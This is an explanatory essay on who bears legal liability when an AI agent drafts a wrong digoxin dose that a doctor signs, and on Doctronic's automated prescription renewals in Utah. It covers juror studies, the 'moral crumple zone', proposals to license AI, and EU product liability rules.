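Ordinary people seem more forgiving of doctors who follow AI advice than the law is. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults one of four accounts of a patient harmed by treatment. In each, an AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Accepting advice to give standard care protected the doctor. When the AI recommended unusual care, participants mostly thought it reasonable to follow the advice, although the law would probably hold the doctor liable. Rejecting that advice and giving standard care gave the doctor no extra protection.

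Jurors may be harsher on a doctor who dismisses a correct warning. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer.

| What the AI did | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Found what the radiologist missed | 73% | 79% |
| Missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| No AI in the account | 56% | 65% |

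If jurors treat draft orders in the same way, a doctor who rejects a draft that turns out to be right leaves a damaging record that they were warned. A doctor who is unsure and worried about lawsuits may then feel safer signing, which is the opposite of what sign-off is meant to achieve.

Participants in both studies read a short account and heard no expert witnesses, whereas real jurors hear experts argue about the standard of care. Most malpractice claims also end before reaching a jury. Neither study tested a complete order that needed only a signature.

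### The hospital

If Dr Rao is an employee, the hospital answers for her negligence at work. Many doctors in American hospitals are independent contractors, which complicates a claim against the hospital. The hospital may still be liable for a contractor if it presented her as one of its staff and the patient relied on that.

The patient could also sue the hospital for its own mistakes. Courts already expect hospitals to check that doctors are competent before letting them practise, and to supervise them. His lawyers could argue that the same duty covers an agent. They would ask whether the hospital tested the agent on its own records, who decided that the agent shouldn't search scanned letters, and whether anyone had complained about old test results. They would also ask why a doctor had 40 drafts to approve at the end of a clinic.

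Cases about older software show that such claims are possible. Kusterbeck reports that Neel Guha of Stanford and a colleague analysed 51 malpractice cases in which patients blamed AI or other software for a physical injury. Most involved defective or malfunctioning software. Dr Rao's case would be harder to prove, because the agent worked as designed and still produced the wrong dose.

### The developer

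American product liability law lets an injured person sue a manufacturer over a dangerous design or a missing warning, but it has been unclear whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal court allowed design claims against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, to go ahead because its chatbot could be a product, as Etkin and Joralemon describe. The company's terms of service did not block the claims. The case settled in January 2026 before an appeal court could review the decision, so other courts don't have to follow it.

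The developer's most promising defence against a failure-to-warn claim comes from drug law. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug company meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the prescriber, who knows the patient and can pass on what matters. The developer could argue that Dr Rao was the intermediary and that its manual told doctors to check the date of every test.

Etkin and Joralemon think this defence may still work when AI operates behind a clinician. They also note that scholars doubt whether a doctor can act as an intermediary for a system whose reasoning she can't see. Here the doctor could see the important fact on her screen, so that doubt is weaker than it would be if the agent had shown only the new dose.

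The doctrine deals with warnings, so it doesn't clearly protect a design that lets a test result from ten months earlier support a new dose of digoxin. If the patient sued over the design, the developer would probably argue that Dr Rao's carelessness caused the harm. The patient could answer that a company selling software to save doctors time should expect them to sign quickly.

A hospital's contract with the vendor may also require one of them to pay the other's losses. *Shadow AI in Consumer Health* reports that OpenAI's terms for its general-purpose assistant put any use of its output at the user's sole risk. A hospital that connects such an assistant to its records needs to know whether its own contract assigns the risk the same way.

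Richard Anderson, who runs the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, expects patients to sue the physician first. In Medical Economics' *'An unstable situation'* (2026), he compares agents with electronic health records, whose makers have faced very few lawsuits. Patients instead sue the doctors and hospitals that use the records. The comparison has limits, since most records software never proposed a dose.

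### The pharmacist

A pharmacist who dispenses the wrong tablets is clearly responsible, but in this case she dispensed exactly what the doctor ordered. The order was for 250 micrograms, which is a legitimate daily dose, and many pharmacists outside hospitals can't see kidney test results.

The claim against the pharmacist would be stronger if her software had warned about the dose for a man of the patient's age and she had dismissed the warning without calling the clinic. It would be even stronger in a hospital, where she could have opened the scanned letter. States differ on how far pharmacists must question a prescription that is valid on its face, so the outcome could depend on where the patient lives.

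### The same order without a signature

Suppose instead that the hospital has approved a rule letting the agent raise digoxin doses by itself, with doctors reviewing a tenth of the changes afterwards. Existing American rules would rarely allow this, but the example shows how the signature affects each party's position.

| Party | With Dr Rao's signature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | The most likely defendant, for signing without a recent kidney test | Exposed if she helped to approve the rule, or reviewed this order afterwards and missed the error |
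| Hospital | Answers for Dr Rao if she is an employee, and for how it set up the agent | The most likely defendant, because it decided that no doctor had to look |
| Developer | Can argue that a professional stood between the agent and the patient | Loses most of that argument |
| Pharmacist | Can usually rely on a plausible order | May be the first professional to see the order, so a court might expect more of her |

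Etkin and Joralemon explain that when no clinician stands between a manufacturer and a patient, courts hold that the manufacturer owes its duty directly to the patient. They write about chatbots that advise patients, and they set the Utah renewals aside as a separate licensing problem. Applying their reasoning to an agent that issues orders is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one.

The patient could still find it harder to get compensation. Without Dr Rao's signature, he loses the defendant whose conduct is easiest to explain to a jury. He has to show instead that the software was defective or that the hospital approved a bad rule, and either claim needs expensive experts.

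### Doctronic's terms and insurance

If Doctronic's pilot in Utah reaches its later phases, most prescription renewals there will no longer carry a doctor's signature. According to Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues compared responsibility for doctor-approved and automated renewals in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026. When a doctor wrongly renews a drug, the patient can turn to a named clinician who is licensed, answers to a medical board and has malpractice insurance. With an automated renewal, responsibility is spread across the developer, a contracted doctor who reviewed earlier requests, the state agency, the pharmacy, and the patient who accepted the terms of service.

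Utah's agreement with Doctronic makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service and leaves injured patients free to seek any remedy the law allows, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic must also cover claims against the office and the licensing division that arise from the company's work. The state suspended some of its own powers to discipline the company, but this doesn't limit patients' right to sue.

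The company's terms of service tried to limit that right. Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, was among those who raised the problem. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) described what the terms contained:

- a statement that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice"
- a denial that the service creates a doctor–patient relationship
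- a statement that the company isn't liable for harm from delayed care or from misreading the service's output
- a cap on damages for each claim, set at $200 or six months of fees, whichever is greater

A renewal costs $4. Someone who renewed five drugs every 90 days would pay about $40 in six months, so the cap for almost any patient would be $200.

The office thought that Doctronic in practice exercises the judgment that exposes a doctor to malpractice claims. The company's own description supports this. Aaron and Robertson (2026), in *The First AI Drug Prescriber*, quote the company as saying that its system "mirrors the clinical decision-making process a licensed physician would follow". The office proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice clause without replacing it, stop denying a doctor–patient relationship for AI renewals, and drop the cap for claims about those renewals.

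It is unclear whether Doctronic has done so. Jaiswal and colleagues still described terms that deny the relationship, cap damages and require patients to arbitrate individually. Their article appeared almost four months after the memorandum, but they may have read the terms well before publication.

American courts often refuse to enforce waivers of negligence in medical care, so a judge might not enforce the malpractice clause. The arbitration clause may matter more, because arbitration is usually private and sets no precedent. If patients' claims go to arbitration, it could be years before courts answer the question that Mello says nobody has asked them.

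Doctronic also has malpractice insurance. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the policy holds the AI to the same standard of accountability as a physician. The insurance protects patients because a young company might otherwise be unable to pay damages for a stroke or a fatal bleed. But liability insurance pays only when the company is legally liable, so it would pay little or nothing if the company's terms succeeded in excluding malpractice claims or capping them at $200.

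### Whose name is on the prescription?

Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, told the Los Angeles Times that each of the company's acne prescriptions carries a clinician's name even though no person writes it, according to HealthDay. Doctronic's renewals also have a named prescriber.

The prescriber's name on a prescription gives the pharmacist someone to call and meets the federal expectation of a licensed practitioner. The pharmacist and the patient can normally also infer from it that this person decided on the treatment, but not once an AI issues prescriptions by itself.

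Utah's promise not to discipline Doctronic's named prescriber doesn't stop a patient from suing her. She could argue that she never treated him and never saw the prescription. A court might still find that she owed him a duty of care if she helped write the rules, reviews the AI's work each week, or is paid for the use of her name. A doctor who agrees to be named should find out what the company expects her to check and whether its insurance covers her.

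Gerke, Parikh and Cohen questioned the pilot's legality in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, although they accept that automated renewal could help in narrow circumstances, according to the University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah’s first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal*. Gerke told the University of Illinois News Bureau that the pilot might violate federal law and that the FDA will decide whether it continues.

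Bressman (2026) argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that Doctronic's software is a medical device under FDA guidance. Utah and the company respond that renewing prescriptions is part of practising medicine, which states regulate. The outcome could affect an injured patient's claim, because in many states a company's breach of a safety law can help prove negligence.

### Is the signer responsible because she could have refused?

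One view is that Dr Rao should answer for the dose because she could have rejected the draft. She had the licence, she knew the patient, and the hospital's process gave her the final decision. Holding her responsible also gives her a reason to check drafts.

Mache and colleagues interviewed 25 German doctors and nurses, who thought that they could hand tasks to an agent but would keep the responsibility. One doctor said that he couldn't tell a patient, "The AI did it, not me." Doctors talked mostly about being accountable for bad outcomes, and nurses about having to notice problems and deal with them at the bedside. Some participants also feared losing control over their own work while remaining responsible for it.

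A psychiatrist interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* gave a similar answer. He thought he would probably be liable as the clinician of record, but said the lack of clear law made each AI-assisted decision feel "like standing on sand". These interviews are evidence of what clinicians expect, which affects how they will use agents, but not of what a court would decide or what would be fair.

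The opposing view is that a signature can simply move blame onto the clinician. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, and in Elish's metaphor the human operator protects the technology in the same way.

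Lawton and colleagues (2024), who are British researchers, applied this idea to medicine. They warned that clinicians who have to approve software's recommendations could become "liability sinks", bearing the legal consequences of the software's mistakes as well as their own. Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, warned Utah about the same thing in a letter supporting the state medical board. It argued that pressure to approve AI output quickly could reduce a doctor's supervision to a rubber stamp.

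A useful way to choose between these views is to ask what another competent doctor would have done with the same screen and the same amount of time. If most would have stopped because the kidney test was ten months old, Dr Rao was careless. If most would have signed, a different doctor would not have protected the patient, and the cause lies mainly in how the hospital or the developer designed the review. The study in which at least 13 of 20 physicians missed each planted error suggests that the design will sometimes be the main cause.

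That evidence could help her in court, because malpractice law relies heavily on what competent doctors do. But it isn't a complete defence, because courts occasionally decide that a common practice is careless. An American court did so in 1932 about running tugboats without working radios, and a jury could do so about signing 40 orders at eight seconds each.

The argument about blame also doesn't justify freeing doctors from all responsibility. A doctor who faces no consequences for signing a change has less reason to read it. And Dr Rao could have caught this error without searching the record, since the date was in front of her. It would be fairer to hold her responsible for what she could reasonably have checked, and the hospital responsible for the time and information it gave her.

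### Should hospitals or developers carry more of it?

Hospitals decide how many drafts reach each doctor, what the agent may search, and which changes need a second approver. They can also measure errors across thousands of orders, which no single doctor can do. These are good reasons to hold hospitals liable for the approval process even when a clinician has signed the change. A small clinic is in a weaker position because it may have no staff who can test an agent and no power to negotiate with a large vendor.

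Developers know the most about the model and can correct a fault for every customer at once. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, told Utah's medical board that developers must be accountable for how their models perform. But a developer can't control whether a hospital scans letters as images that the agent can't read, or switches off a warning that doctors find annoying.

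In most American states a jury can divide fault among several defendants by percentage, so it doesn't have to choose one of them. The jury would need to know which failure produced the wrong dose.

| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The screen showed the test's date, and the doctor had time to read it | The doctor |
| The doctor had 40 drafts and a few minutes | The hospital |
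| The hospital left scanned letters out of the agent's search | The hospital |
| The agent labelled a ten-month-old test "current" | The developer |
| The developer changed the model without telling anyone, and the agent stopped checking dates | The developer |
| The pharmacy's software warned about the dose, and nobody called the clinic | The pharmacist |

Several of these can be true at once. Dividing responsibility this way would still be better than blaming whoever signed, because each party would answer for failures it can do something about.

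### A licence for AI

In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) propose licensing AI much as states license doctors and nurse practitioners. Under the plan, as summarised by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, an AI would first have to pass technical tests for each task, then work under supervision at an accredited centre, as a new doctor does during residency. Its licence would specify what it may do, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital would decide which of those tasks to allow, and could withdraw permission. A board would repeat the tests every year, investigate complaints, and suspend or revoke the licence if necessary.

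The plan would also make the supervising clinician and the institution liable for an AI with a restricted licence and for higher-risk tasks. Developers would become liable as the AI gained more autonomy, for example over lower-risk tasks.

This would settle who is liable when an AI renews an antihistamine by itself, but it would do little for Dr Rao. Raising a dose of digoxin is a high-risk task, so she and the hospital would remain liable for an error that the developer's software introduced. The patients at greatest risk would also be the least able to recover money from the developer.

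A licence also provides no compensation for a patient's broken hip, so the developer would need insurance. An editorial published alongside the proposal, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, notes that it is difficult to define who is responsible. One company may build a model, a second may adapt it for prescribing and a third may connect it to the record. A board that suspended the licence would have to decide which company had to fix the problem.

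The proposal is more immediately useful as a criticism of Utah's approach. Bressman objects that companies there set their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them, and start treating patients before they have studied performance properly. A common national test would address that objection even if nobody called the result a licence. For now, state licensing laws assume that the licence holder is human, and some states have passed laws to keep licences limited to humans, according to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*.

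### Europe's new rules on defective software

European Union countries must bring a new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and defines software, including AI, as a product. A patient who proves that a defect caused an injury can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness.

Several of the directive's provisions would help the patient in the digoxin case:

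- A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes a defect or its effect too difficult to prove, the court can presume it once the patient shows that it is likely.
- The developer can't use its terms of service to exclude or limit liability to the patient.
- The developer's liability to the patient doesn't shrink because someone else, such as Dr Rao, also contributed to the harm. The developer may be able to recover part of the money from her or the hospital afterwards.

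The last provision removes much of the value of arguing that a professional stood in between. Terms like Doctronic's $200 cap would also fail.

The patient would still have to show that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect, unless a presumption applies. That could be hard to prove if the agent comes with instructions for doctors to check every draft. A developer might say that occasional errors are normal and that sign-off exists to catch them. The patient could answer that doctors often miss such errors, and that a safe design must allow for this. The directive leaves that question to the courts. It covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so earlier software stays under the old rules unless a later change is large enough to make it a new product.

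The directive doesn't change the rules for the doctor. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology*, a review of AI and European law, explains that physicians must meet a professional standard but don't guarantee that their equipment works. The profession doesn't yet have a standard for using AI, so courts would have to ask whether the doctor took reasonable care.

### What the audit trail can settle

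A complete audit trail would resolve many of the factual disputes in Dr Rao's case. It would show that the agent rather than Dr Rao drafted the dose, which model version it used, and that it never opened the scanned letter. It would also show that the screen displayed the old test with its date, and when Dr Rao signed.

The log can't show whether she thought about the order. The time she took to sign is unreliable evidence, because she may have signed in eight seconds after studying the patient's chart that morning and deciding to raise the dose, or taken four minutes because she was on the telephone. If she opened the link to the kidney test, the log records the click but not whether she read the date. Even an edit is weak evidence, as the experiment with drafted messages showed.

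A written reason would help a little more. "Heart rate 110, kidney test normal" would show what she relied on and reveal her mistake. But a doctor can paste the same sentence into every order, and an agent could draft it for her.

Signing times across many orders are more informative than the time for a single order. If Dr Rao usually takes a minute to review a change to a high-risk drug but took eight seconds over this one, the lapse looks like hers. If every doctor in the clinic signs such changes in eight seconds, the log is better evidence against the hospital than against her, because the hospital had the figures and let the practice continue. A hospital that records signing times should therefore also review them.

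The audit trail is useful only to people who can see it. Public Citizen wants medical boards to require records of what information an AI used, what it recommended and how the clinician responded. A patient suing a hospital can normally get at least his own medical record. Utah waived Doctronic's duty to give patients their records, so a patient harmed by one of its prescription renewals might have to begin a legal claim to find out what information the AI had about him.
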